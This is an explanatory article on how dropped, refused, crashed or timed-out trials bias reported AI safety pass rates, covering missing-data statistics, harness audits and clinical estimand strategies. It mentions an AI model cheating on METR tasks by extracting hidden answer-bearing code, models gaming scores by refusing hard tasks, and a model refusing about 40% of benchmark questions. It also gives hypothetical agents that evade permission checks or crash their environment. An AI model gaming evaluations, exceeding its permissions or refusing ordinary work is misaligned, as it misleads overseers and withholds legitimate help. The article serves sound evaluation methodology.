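# How many dropped or refused evaluation trials would overturn a reported safety pass rate?

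## Why does leaving out a trial change a pass rate?

In a safety evaluation, evaluators give an AI system many tasks and check whether it behaves acceptably each time. The headline result is usually a pass rate, the share of attempts that the system passed. Some attempts end without a verdict because the system declines to take part, the software crashes, a time limit runs out, or the grading fails. Evaluators often leave these attempts out of the rate. If those attempts would have gone worse than the rest, the published rate is too high. Statisticians have worked on missing data for half a century, mostly for surveys and medical studies, and have indices that measure how different the missing outcomes would have to be from the observed ones to change a conclusion.

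### Trials, harnesses and scorers

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trial as one attempt at one task. Evaluators often run several trials per task because the same model can behave differently each time. The harness is the software that runs the trials. It calls the model, records what happens, and scores and aggregates the results. Within the harness, a scorer, which Anthropic calls a "grader", assigns each trial a pass or a fail. The scorer can be ordinary code, a person, or another language model. Using a language model as the scorer is called "LLM-as-a-judge" in the glossary of *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by NAAIMES, an international network of government AI evaluators.

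A simple safety trial sends the model a harmful request, such as one for working instructions to make a nerve agent, and the model passes if it declines. A trial of an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, can test whether it stays within its permissions. Suppose a customer-service agent may issue refunds of up to $100, but only after checking the customer's identity. The scorer reads the record of the agent's actions and fails the trial if the agent refunded $250 or issued a refund without checking.

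A trial is scored if its verdict counts toward the published pass rate, and excluded if the evaluator attempted it but left it out. If there are n scored trials, of which s passed, and m excluded trials, the total is N = n + m and the reported pass rate is s/n. For example, if an evaluator attempts 500 trials and excludes 40, and 451 of the 460 scored trials pass, the reported pass rate is 451/460, or 98.04%.

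### The bias identity

Let q be the pass rate that the excluded trials would have had if each had reached a verdict. Nobody knows q, but the arithmetic that ties it to the full pass rate is exact. Of the m excluded trials, mq would have passed, so all N trials together would show s + mq passes. Dividing by N gives

$$\text{full pass rate} = \frac{s + mq}{N} = \frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{s}{n} + \frac{m}{N}\cdot q$$

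This is an average of the two groups' pass rates, weighted by the size of each group. Subtract it from the reported rate and what remains is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{s}{n} - \text{full pass rate} = \frac{m}{N}\left(\frac{s}{n} - q\right)$$

Leaving out trials biases the pass rate by the share of trials excluded times the gap between the pass rates of the included and excluded trials. Chen and Heitjan (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Incomplete Data via Unmeasured Confounding*, state the same identity for the mean of any partly observed quantity and use it to build a sensitivity index.

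With the numbers above, the full pass rate is 90.2% plus 8 percentage points times q. If 32 of the 40 excluded trials would have passed, q is 80%, the gap is 18.04 points, and the bias is 8% of that, or 1.44 points. The full pass rate would then be 483/500, or 96.6%. Each additional excluded trial that would have failed instead of passing lowers the full pass rate by 0.2 points, so for any threshold one can count how many such fails would overturn the conclusion (the tipping count).

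The change in the pass rate is the share of trials excluded multiplied by the gap, so neither number is informative alone. Excluding 1% of trials with a gap of 90 points changes the rate more (0.9 points) than excluding 20% with a gap of 2 points (0.4 points). Readers can't calculate the change if a report gives s/n without saying how many trials it left out. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), on audits of social bias, notes that the denominator of a reported rate is unspecified without a refusal rate.

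A reported rate this high can also be too high by much more than it can be too low. Excluded trials can't pass more than 100% of the time, so q can exceed 98.04% by at most 1.96 points, and the reported rate can be at most 0.16 points too low. Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026) warn that a model could raise its score on *BioSecBench-Surveillance*, a test of AI agents on pathogen genomics, by refusing tasks it would probably fail, because the pass rate leaves out refusals. They saw no sign of this in the models they tested.

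### Rubin's three kinds of missingness

Whether there is a gap depends on why the trials went missing. Let Y = 1 for a trial that passes, or would have passed, and Y = 0 otherwise. Let G = 1 for an excluded trial and G = 0 for a scored one. Jing (2024), in *Local Sensitivity to Nonignorable Missingness in the Overdispersed Count Outcome*, also uses G = 1 for a missing outcome, but Chen and Heitjan use it for an *observed* one, so a coefficient copied from one paper into the other's formula will have the wrong sign.

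In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes missing data. For the kind of inference behind an ordinary standard error, Rubin required the missing data to be "missing at random" and the observed data to be "observed at random". Together, these conditions roughly amount to "missing completely at random". Textbooks now present three classes of missing data and tend to credit Rubin's paper with all of them, but Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that Rubin's paper did not mention "missing completely at random".

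Data are *missing completely at random* when every trial has the same chance of exclusion, regardless of its task or outcome. Stef van Buuren's textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose battery runs out. An equivalent for an evaluation would be a power cut that stops the harness while 40 of the 500 trials are still waiting in a shuffled queue. Those 40 are a random sample of the 500, so they differ from the scored trials only by chance. Trials already running when the power fails fit this definition less well, because long trials are more likely than short ones to be running at any given moment.

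Data are *missing at random* when the chance of exclusion varies with facts the evaluator has recorded but, among trials that are alike in those facts, does not depend on the outcome. The textbook's scale gives more blanks on a soft surface than on a hard one, and someone has written down the surface. The counterpart here is a set of timeouts that depend only on a known task length. Suppose 400 of the 500 tasks are short and 100 are long, and that all 40 exclusions are long tasks that timed out. Suppose also that the scored trials split like this:

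| Task length | Trials | Excluded | Scored | Passes | Pass rate of scored trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 400 | 0 | 400 | 396 | 99.0% |
| Long | 100 | 40 | 60 | 55 | 91.7% |
| All | 500 | 40 | 460 | 451 | 98.04% |

If only task length affects whether a trial times out, the best estimate of the pass rate for the 40 missing long tasks is the 91.7% observed on the other 60. Weighting each row by all its trials, including the missing ones, then gives a full pass rate of 97.5%. The raw 98.04% is therefore biased even though the data are missing at random, but the evaluator can correct it by accounting for length. Statisticians call missingness *ignorable* when it does not bias the standard analysis because exclusion is unrelated to the outcome once the analysis accounts for the observed facts. These timeouts are ignorable for the weighted rate but not for the raw one. If a pass rate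 is reported with no recorded facts to adjust for, Jing's account of the univariate case applies, and the data are missing at random only if outcome and exclusion are not associated at all.

Data are *missing not at random* (also called nonignorable missingness) when the chance of exclusion depends on the unseen outcome even after adjusting for what was observed, as when a scale fails to give a reading more often for heavy objects. In safety testing, this could happen if an agent told to stay inside one folder deletes system files elsewhere, which crashes the virtual machine and leads the harness to log an infrastructure error. The trial is then left out of the pass rate *because* the agent misbehaved. A scorer can also cause this kind of missingness. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, one judge declined to give a verdict on a quarter of the items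 in a relevance-grading task, while another declined none on identical prompts. If a judge declines to grade text that contains dangerous material, the ungraded trials will tend to be those in which the tested model complied with a harmful request.

A timeout error in a log may mean that the task was long or that the agent spent an hour trying to get around a permission check, and the error message doesn't show which.

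### Testing for ignorable missingness

No test on the 500 records can establish that the exclusions are ignorable. The harness records 451 passes, 9 fails and 40 blanks whether 39 of the 40 excluded trials would have passed or only 20. The full pass rate is 98.0% in the first case and 94.2% in the second, but any statistical test returns the same answer in both because its input is the same. Chen and Heitjan call ignorability generally untestable for this reason, among others. Héraud-Bousquet, Larsen and colleagues (2012) likewise write in *Practical considerations for sensitivity analysis after multiple imputation* that data missing at random and data missing not at random cannot be distinguished in practice.

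An evaluator can compare excluded and scored trials on whatever the harness recorded. A clear difference is evidence that the trials are not missing completely at random, but finding no difference is much weaker evidence that they are. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, ran this comparison on the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused. Their mean difficulty score was 0.309, against 0.262 for the tasks it answered, and a rank test found no significant difference (p = 0.47). Yet the refusals clustered by task family. The model refused every task in 12 of the 32 families, none in 16, and some in the other 4. Comparing difficulty alone missed this pattern, and the paper warns that a non-significant result does not establish that data are missing at random.

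The assumption therefore has to come from knowledge of how trials get lost. In medicine, Zamanian, von Kleist and colleagues (2024) list ten ways hospital records come to have gaps, including a patient's refusal, and work out what each implies for the analysis (*Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data*). Where such knowledge is insufficient, the remaining option is to vary q and see how much the answer changes.

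### Standard errors and sample size

Evaluators increasingly publish error bars with their scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) urged them to report a standard error and the number of questions, and NAAIMES now includes error bars in its advice. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its long-run average over repeated samples. For a proportion, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula, which assumes independent trials:

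$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{s}{n}$$

With 451 passes in 460 trials, the standard error is 0.65 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the pass rate, from 96.8% to 99.3%. The ends of the interval are called confidence limits, and the lower one is the one that matters for a safety claim.

Near 100% the textbook interval is unreliable. If all 460 trials had passed, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain. Even away from that extreme it runs narrow: in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions per test, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, whose lower limit is

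$$L = \frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 451 out of 460 the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 99.0%.

A confidence interval from the scored trials measures how much the rate might vary if the evaluator drew another sample of trials that reach a verdict. It does not account for the excluded trials. Adding trials narrows the interval but does not remove the bias, because the bias identity includes the excluded share, which does not shrink as the evaluation grows. If the example were ten times larger, it would have 5,000 trials, 400 exclusions and 4,510 passes among 4,600 scored. The standard error would fall to 0.20 points and the Wilson interval would narrow to 97.6–98.4%. If 80% of the excluded trials would again have passed, the full rate would still be 96.6%, which the smaller evaluation's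 interval included but this one does not.

Large surveys have the same problem. Chen and Heitjan reanalyse a 1993 survey of 6,136 Edinburgh students, 37.6% of whom declined to say whether they had ever had sexual intercourse. Among those who answered, 73.2% said yes, with a standard error of 0.72 points. If the rate among those who declined differed by only 5 points, the bias would be 1.9 points, more than two and a half standard errors.

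### Two ways to model exclusion

A *selection model* combines the pass rate of all trials, Pr(Y = 1), with the probability that a trial is excluded given its outcome, Pr(G = 1 | Y). A common choice for the second part is a logistic model, in which the log odds of exclusion are γ₀ + γ₁Y. If γ₁ = 0, exclusion does not depend on the outcome.

A *pattern-mixture model* combines the share of trials excluded, Pr(G = 1), with separate pass rates for excluded and scored trials, Pr(Y = 1 | G). The bias identity has this form. The data don't determine q, the pass rate among excluded trials, so the analyst must assume a value for it or try a range.

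The two models can describe the same situation, and Jing notes that Bayes' rule leads from the pattern-mixture description to the missingness mechanism. If 32 of the 40 excluded trials would have passed, as before, the pattern-mixture description is that excluded trials pass 80% of the time and scored ones 98.04%. The selection description is that, of the 500 trials, the evaluator lost 8 of the 17 fails (47%) but only 32 of the 483 passes (6.6%). Which version is easier to judge depends on what the evaluator knows. An engineer who understands how often misbehaviour crashes the harness can judge whether 47% is plausible, while someone who has rerun a few of the lost trials can make a better guess at q.

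## What happens to refused, crashed and timed-out trials today?

The calculations so far assume that m, the number of excluded trials, is known. Readers of published evaluations usually don't know it, because harnesses tend to handle missing verdicts internally and print only a final score. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) read the code of 50 popular repositories for evaluating and training AI systems and found that none shows the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside its headline score.

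### The audit of 50 repositories

Masters and colleagues picked the repositories by hand within five categories. Each repository had to have a code change within the past 12 months, produce a number that a paper would cite, and contain the code that turns individual results into that number. They did not select for popularity, and the sample ranges from projects with about 150 GitHub stars to projects with more than 40,000. The last requirement excluded some well-known projects, such as OpenHands, an agent platform that keeps its evaluation code in a separate repository, and AgentHarm, a benchmark dataset of harmful agent tasks that has no aggregation code of its own.

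Because code changes, in April 2026 they recorded the exact version of each repository they read. They accepted a claim about a repository only if specific lines in that version directly showed the behaviour, so anyone can check those lines.

Reading the code shows what a harness would do with a crashed trial, but not how many trials crashed in any published result. The sample isn't random, so its proportions don't estimate how common each practice is across the field. Of the 50, 15 are frameworks for training models by reinforcement learning, where a lost trial distorts the training signal rather than a published pass rate. The other 35 are more relevant here and include agent software, general harnesses, and benchmarks such as SWE-bench and WebArena.

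Each repository got a severity score from 0 to 3:

- **0:** the repository shows all failures alongside its metrics.
- **1:** it logs failures but leaves them out of the denominator, with no count for each kind.
- **2:** it has at least one of seven faulty code patterns, and readers of the published results can't tell.
- **3:** one of the patterns changes the number a paper would cite.

No repository scored 0. Nine entries scored 1, 31 scored 2 and 11 scored 3. The 50 repositories have 51 entries because OpenAI's simple-evals library has two, a 3 for its SimpleQA benchmark code and a 1 for the rest of the library.

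A high score doesn't mean the reported rate is too high. Masters and colleagues describe the 31 middle entries as dropping failures with no visible counter, but some of those repositories, including aider and promptfoo, count failures as wrong answers, which lowers the rate.

The seven patterns are as follows.

| Pattern | What the code does | What becomes of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Records a score of 0 when the scoring function crashes | Filled in as a fail |
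| P2 | Discards a whole group of training attempts if all of them got the same score | Dropped |
| P3 | Saves results only after a clean exit, so interrupted or over-budget trials never reach the results file | Dropped |
| P4 | Averages over the trials that reached the last step, without recording how many started | Dropped |
| P5 | Deletes an entire multi-turn trial because of an error in one turn | Dropped |
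| P6 | Assigns a fixed score when it can't read the judge's verdict | Filled in, usually as a fail |
| P7 | Builds a training set from only the trials that a biased harness marked as correct | Passes the bias on to another model |

P2 and P7 mostly concern training. The other five can all affect a published pass rate.

### Which way the score moves

In SWE-bench, a model has to fix real bugs in software projects by writing a patch, a file of code changes. The official harness counts a trial as a fail if the container (the isolated environment where the tests run) breaks, but drops the trial from the denominator if the model submits an empty patch. An empty patch can't fix a bug, so dropping it can only raise the score.

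Masters and colleagues measured this effect on two public submissions that both ran GPT-4o, inside different agent software. SWE-agent had no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless had none for 4. Excluding those tasks raises SWE-agent's pass rate by a relative ninth (500/450) and Agentless's by less than 1%, so Agentless's lead shrinks from 15.6 points to 13.3. The published lead was 15.6 points, so the leaderboard seems to have kept all 500 tasks here and counted missing patches as failures, even though the grading code filters out empty patches.

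SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and a language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One of its scores, accuracy given attempted, is the number correct divided by the number correct or incorrect. A model that gets 300 of 1,000 questions right, gets 100 wrong and declines the other 600 scores 75% on this measure, but it answered only 30% of the questions correctly. Readers can tell from the name that the score excludes abstentions, but not that the code also labels a trial "not attempted" when it can't read the grader's reply. Excluding the trials with that label raises the score if they would have had lower accuracy than the rest.

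MT-Bench also uses a language model as the judge, to rate a chatbot's answers. When FastChat, the software behind the benchmark, finds no rating in the expected format, it stores a −1, then removes every −1 before taking the average. This could move the score either way. If the judge's ratings are unreadable more often for bad answers, the average comes out too high. Two models can also swap ranks because the judge failed more often on one of them, and nobody could detect this from the published averages. FastChat also discards head-to-head comparisons behind Chatbot Arena, a widely cited ranking of chatbots, when it can't read the judge's choice.

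WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites. When a task crashes, the code logs the error and moves on to the next task. At the end it averages the scores it has, which leaves out the crashed tasks. The average is too high if those tasks would have failed more often than the others, which is plausible where an agent's odd behaviour causes the crash. VisualWebArena, a related benchmark, similarly drops a task if the judge's reply doesn't contain the word "correct" or an image fails to download.

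aider, a coding assistant with its own benchmark, moves the score in the opposite direction. Its benchmark stores a row for each exception (an error that halts the program) and divides by the total number of rows. An exception therefore adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. A network fault lowers the model's score exactly as a wrong answer would, and the output has no count of such faults.

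Even a single benchmark can have several rules for counting a timed-out trial. Suppose a container times out halfway through the tests of one SWE-bench task. Masters and colleagues traced the code of four repositories and found that the official harness would report 0 passes out of N, two agent packages would report 0 out of N − 1, and a training library called verifiers might retry the task and report 1 out of N.

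Their evidence is less clear on how much this affects published scores. The largest change they report from re-grading the same outputs is 20.9 points, but it came from changing the definition of a pass on a benchmark of machine-learning competitions. Of their re-grading cases, only SWE-bench isolates the effect of missing trials, which was 2.3 points. They propose publishing the record of every run with a "drops manifest" that lists what each score left out.

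### Dropping a trial and filling in a value

The audit covers two quite different faults. A harness that drops a trial shrinks the denominator to n. A harness that fills in a value keeps the denominator at N and makes up a verdict. If it fills in a fail every time, the reported rate is s/N, and the error is

$$\frac{s}{N} - \frac{s+mq}{N} = -\frac{mq}{N}$$

where q is again the share of the missing trials that would have passed. In the earlier example, where 32 of the 40 excluded trials would have passed, dropping them made the rate 1.44 points too high. Filling in 40 fails gives 90.2%, which is 6.4 points too low.

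Filling in scores for missing trials is harder for a reader to notice than dropping them. If a report gives 460 scored trials on a 500-task benchmark, readers can work out that 40 are missing, but if the harness filled in those 40 as fails, the report gives 500 trials and the count looks complete.

In the first round of *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulation in which language models run companies in a supply chain, the software treated each failed call to a model as an order of zero units and logged a rule violation. This happened in 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model and in 8 calls to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which had hit a limit on requests per minute. In a second round, DeepSeek's model still failed seven times because it used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. The evaluators now record failed calls separately, and they recommend that others also report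 separately the number of cases where "the agent never decided".

A safety test could record a pass for a trial that produced no answer. When a provider's content filter blocks a request, lighteval, one of the audited harnesses, returns an empty response. It scores that response as wrong on a knowledge test, but a scorer that checks for dangerous text would find none and pass it.

The same failures can even count toward one metric in a results table but not another. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if a formal mathematical statement matches its informal version, excludes failures from precision, recall and the F1 score (measures built from counts of right and wrong classifications) but includes them in the denominator of accuracy.

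### How Inspect records a trial

Inspect is an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In Inspect, a task item is a "sample" and each attempt at it is an "epoch", so a trial in this report is one sample in one epoch.

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* sets out three outcomes. The scorer can return a verdict, which counts in the denominator. It can raise an error, for example because a container died, which leaves the trial without a score. Or it can mark the trial "unscored" if the scorer ran properly but couldn't get a verdict, typically because a grader model's output was unreadable. Inspect leaves unscored trials out of the metrics but keeps the reason.

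The built-in scorers that extract answers mark a trial incorrect if the tested model ignores the required answer format, but a trial is left unscored if the grader ignores its own format. This seems right to the extent that a model is responsible for its own output and not for its grader's. It still calls for caution because, as the previous section explained, a grader may fail more often on transcripts that contain something dangerous.

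UK AISI gives an example with four samples. One is correct, one is incorrect, one ends in a scoring error, and one has an unreadable grader verdict. Accuracy is 1/2. Inspect counts two samples as scored and one, the unreadable verdict, as unscored. The sample with the scoring error is in neither count and appears only in its own log entry. So n is 2 and m is 2, but someone who read only those counts would think m was 1.

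Several settings change what happens to errors, as described in UK AISI's *Handling Errors*:

- *fail_on_error* sets how many errors a run may have. By default the first error stops the whole run. A value of 0.1 tolerates errors in up to 10% of samples, and *False* tolerates any number.
- *retry_on_error* runs a failed sample again, which can bias results in its own way.
- *score_on_error* scores whatever the agent had done before the error. If the errored sample in the example had crashed during the task itself, and its partial work had earned an "incorrect", accuracy would be 1/3 instead of 1/2.
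- *fail_on_refusal* turns a refusal that the provider flags into an error. By default it isn't one, and Inspect scores the sample on whatever the agent produced.

The strict default protects well against silent exclusion, but it's impractical for a long agent evaluation, where one failed container would end a run of several hundred trials. Evaluators therefore have a strong reason to loosen it. There is also a recovery option for runs that crashed with some samples hanging. It marks those samples as errors and, if no others are missing, closes the log with the status "success". A log with that status can therefore contain excluded trials.

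The audit gave Inspect a 1, and Masters and colleagues treated it as close to a positive example. They objected that with *fail_on_error=False* the April 2026 version dropped errored samples from the accuracy calculation without counting them by category. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, a documentation page that predates the audit, fits that description. It says that failed samples get no score and that a warning appears in the terminal and the log viewer, where the person running the evaluation would see it but a reader of the resulting paper wouldn't. The page includes neither the unscored mark nor the option to score errored samples.

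The current documentation has both, along with counts of scored and unscored samples for each metric and standard reason codes such as "refusal" and "grader_failed". This answers a good part of the audit's complaint. However, the counts may not be enough to recover m, because by default Inspect averages repeated attempts at a task before it counts. A task with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt gets a score of 1.0 and counts as one scored sample and zero unscored. An evaluation with five attempts per task could lose four of them on every task and still show no unscored samples in its summary. The individual attempts remain in the log, so the evaluator can count them, but the reader of a report depends on the evaluator having done so.

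Identifying refusals also takes care. *JudgeSense*, the benchmark of judge models, sorts every call into a verdict, a refusal or malformed output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each use a different code for a declined request. A harness that recognises only one company's code would report a refusal rate of zero for the other two.

### Counting every missing answer as wrong

*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions from Japan's licensing exams for 11 health professions, counts refusals, unreadable answers, server errors and missing results as wrong. The denominator is 12,484 questions for every model that takes the full set. Xun, Liu and colleagues removed 93 questions beforehand because the health ministry had withdrawn them or had not published a usable official answer. This exclusion can't favour one model over another, since it doesn't depend on the models' responses.

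They use a fixed denominator because it prevents "systems from improving apparent accuracy by abstaining on difficult items". It also makes scores comparable across models and leaves nothing for the evaluator to decide after seeing the results. But the score then reflects the reliability of the servers a model ran on as well as the model's knowledge. A fixed denominator also penalises some sensible behaviour. In one experiment, Xun and colleagues removed the images from questions that needed them. Some replies from the GPT-5 family left the answer empty and explained that the figure was missing, and these counted as wrong.

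*AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, instead excluded 38 of 7,952 results. Most came from a question with outdated content, but six were unreadable replies from two Claude models, three were timeouts and one was a rejected request. These exclusions do little harm because the evaluators disclosed them so fully. In the "blind" part of the test, counting unreadable replies as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score of 82.2% by 1.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's 74.3% by 0.6 points, and would change none of the evaluators' conclusions.

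### Rules in evaluators' reports

Many evaluators now rerun a trial when the fault is in the test equipment rather than the agent. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) adopted the rule that infrastructure faults are "rerun, never counted" after its first run had counted 30 connection errors as failures. Later, the robot's vision service went offline and the agent correctly reported that vision was down, but the scorer marked this as a failure. The evaluators now treat any trial with a connection error in the vision service as inconclusive, whatever the outcome.

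In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), the evaluators likewise reran a trial if the test setup decided its outcome. They also reviewed all 1,910 exchanges with the simulated user, a program that plays the agent's customer, and found 11% of its decisions wrong. They excluded trials from any measure those errors had spoiled. For each configuration of 882 trials, they list the number of reruns, unmeasured trials and exclusions. Few other evaluators publish such detailed counts.

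An agent can itself cause an infrastructure fault. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks and servers, addresses this by retrying only failures that occur before the agent starts work. Everything after that is scored, on the principle that "an agent cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". If the agent damages the system so badly that the scorer can't run, the trial gets zero and stays in the denominator. Under this rule, the agent in the previous section that deleted system files and crashed its own virtual machine would score zero.

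*From Evidence to Action* (2026), on agents that use tools, has a different safeguard, which is to report coverage (the number of scored runs divided by the number planned). In its additional experiments, coverage was 2,062 of 2,073, or 99.47%. Some analyses leave out the 11 unscored runs, while a paired comparison of harnesses counts unscored runs as unsuccessful. The paper also adds a rule: "Unscored runs are not interpreted as refusals or successful non-action". Without it, an agent that did nothing because its connection failed could pass a test of whether it avoids harmful actions.

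Evaluators agree much less about timeouts. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), on AI agents that try to break into computer systems, excludes a trial if a turn limit stopped an agent that was still making progress. It groups these trials with crashes and policy refusals as "system-level interruptions rather than reasoning failures". *ETA* (2026), on agents that control robots, instead counts running out of time or tokens in a working environment as a failure. Inspect scores a trial that hits its limit on whatever the agent has done so far, and UK AISI expects that score to be "incorrect" nearly always. In a safety test, however, the score might well be a pass if the limit stops the agent before it does anything harmful.

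How these trials are handled can greatly affect the results. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that timeouts accounted for more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A 20-point gap between two agent programs running GPT 5.4 closed when the agents got more time.

So many rules are defensible that an evaluator could pick the most flattering one after seeing the scores. To prevent this, the protocol in *ETA* sets a rule: "Exclusion rules and the primary denominator must be fixed before seeing results". Under this rule, an evaluator who planned to include every launched trial keeps contaminated trials in the main rate and reports the rate without them only as a diagnostic.

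METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran into an extreme case when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer, and METR (2026) warned that the result "depends heavily" on how it detected and treated these attempts. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure (METR's standard rule), 71 hours with the cheating attempts dropped, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). METR considered none of the three estimates robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, dropping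 the attempts meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks.

### Refusals in system cards

Developers report their own tests of a new model in a system card. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's card for that model on its tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic used a model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for refusals or sandbagging (deliberately poor performance). A check like this can show whether refusals are distorting the results as a whole, but not how many refusals are behind any particular score.

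Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes trials that a second model finished, which were neither dropped nor automatically counted as failures. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can hand a task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. According to a summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026), this happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench. Those trials stayed in the denominator, and their results depended partly on Opus 4.8's work. R&D World (2026) lists the resulting scores as 84.3 for Fable 5 and 88.0 for Mythos 5.

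DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from outside testers of Fable 5, who had to decide for themselves how to score refused and diverted tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of agent tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. Leaving out the diverted tasks would have raised the score by only 0.8 points. The scoring rule made a far larger difference on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. If the higher figure leaves refusals out, Fable 5 refused about 40% of the questions.

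## Is a refusal missing data or a result?

Claude Fable 5's two scores on GPQA Diamond can both be correct because they measure different things. The lower score is the share of all questions for which a user would get a right answer. Under that definition, a refusal is a result, not missing data. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the pass rate should measure before counting the missing trials.

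Clinical trials have the same problem when patients stop taking a drug or die before the last measurement. The main guidance is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually called E9(R1). It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators and companies.

### Missing data and intercurrent events

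An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. ICH defines it by the treatment, the population, the variable measured for each patient, and a summary of that variable across the population. For a pass rate, these are the system under test (with or without its safeguards), the set of tasks, the rule for what counts as a pass, and the share of trials that pass. ICH designed the framework to compare treatments but also applies it to single-group trials, which are closer to measuring one system's pass rate.

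A blank in a table of results can mean that an outcome wasn't collected or that it doesn't exist. ICH treats data as missing if they would have helped to estimate the chosen estimand but nobody collected them. An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and affects what a measurement means or whether it exists. A patient's outcome is missing if the trial ends before it is known, but blood pressure readings after a patient's death aren't missing, because they don't exist. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) classifies loss to follow-up as missing data, not as an intercurrent event.

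Unlike a power cut during an evaluation, which causes missing data, a refusal is better seen as an intercurrent event because it is something the system did in response to the task. The estimand determines whether a refusal also leaves data missing, and therefore affects m, the number of excluded trials. ICH recommends recording why data are missing, because "loss to follow-up" sometimes means that a patient quit a drug that wasn't working. A harness that logs a refusal as "no output" loses the same kind of information.

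### The five strategies

ICH lists five strategies for intercurrent events and allows a different one for each kind of event. *tteICE* (2026), which presents software for these analyses, phrases the strategies as questions, and we can do the same for evaluations. The earlier example had 500 trials, with 451 passes among the 460 that were scored. Suppose that 30 of the 40 excluded trials were refusals and 10 were crashes. The last column gives the pass rate if all the trials still missing had failed, and then if all had passed.

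| Strategy | Question | The 30 refusals | Possible pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (refusal passes) | How often does the system avoid harm, including by declining? | Passes | 96.2–98.2% |
| Composite (refusal fails) | How often does it complete the task acceptably? | Fails | 90.2–92.2% |
| Hypothetical | What would it have done if it hadn't refused? | Missing | 90.2–98.2% |
| Treatment policy | How do trials end, whatever happens on the way? | Scored on the final result | Depends on those scores |
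| While on treatment | How does it behave until it refuses? | Scored on the earlier steps | Depends on those scores |
| Principal stratum | How does it behave on tasks it would attempt? | Outside the population | 96.0–98.1% |

The principal stratum row assumes that the system would have attempted the 10 crashed tasks. With a 95% threshold, the conclusion holds in the first and last rows regardless of how the crashed trials would have gone. It fails in the second row and is undecided in the third. ICH uses the term "sensitivity analysis" only for varying the assumptions behind a single estimand, so an evaluator who reports two of these rows has measured two different things and hasn't tested how robust either one is.

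With a composite strategy, the analyst doesn't have to guess how refused trials would have gone, but the value assigned to them has to make sense. In ICH's example, a patient stops a drug because of its side effects, and the analyst can count stopping as a treatment failure. Counting a refusal as a pass makes sense for a request to build a weapon but not for a request to fix a spreadsheet.

The hypothetical strategy requires specifying the hypothetical scenario. ICH warns that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. "If the model had not refused" is just as vague. The provider could have switched off a filter, the user could have reworded the request, or the developer could have trained a version that doesn't refuse. Each of these scenarios could give a different pass rate.

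Under the treatment policy strategy, the final result counts regardless of what happened earlier. This strategy suits Fable 5's fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because these tasks trigger the fallback. That result is useful for judging Fable 5 as a product, but it doesn't measure what the underlying model can do. ICH rules this strategy out for events like death, after which there is nothing to measure, and the same reasoning applies to a refusal that ends the trial.

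Under the while-on-treatment strategy, an agent that refuses to continue after 12 tool calls is scored on those 12 calls. An agent that stops after one call has had little chance to break a rule, so the report should also include when refusals happened. ICH asks for similar timing information in drug trials.

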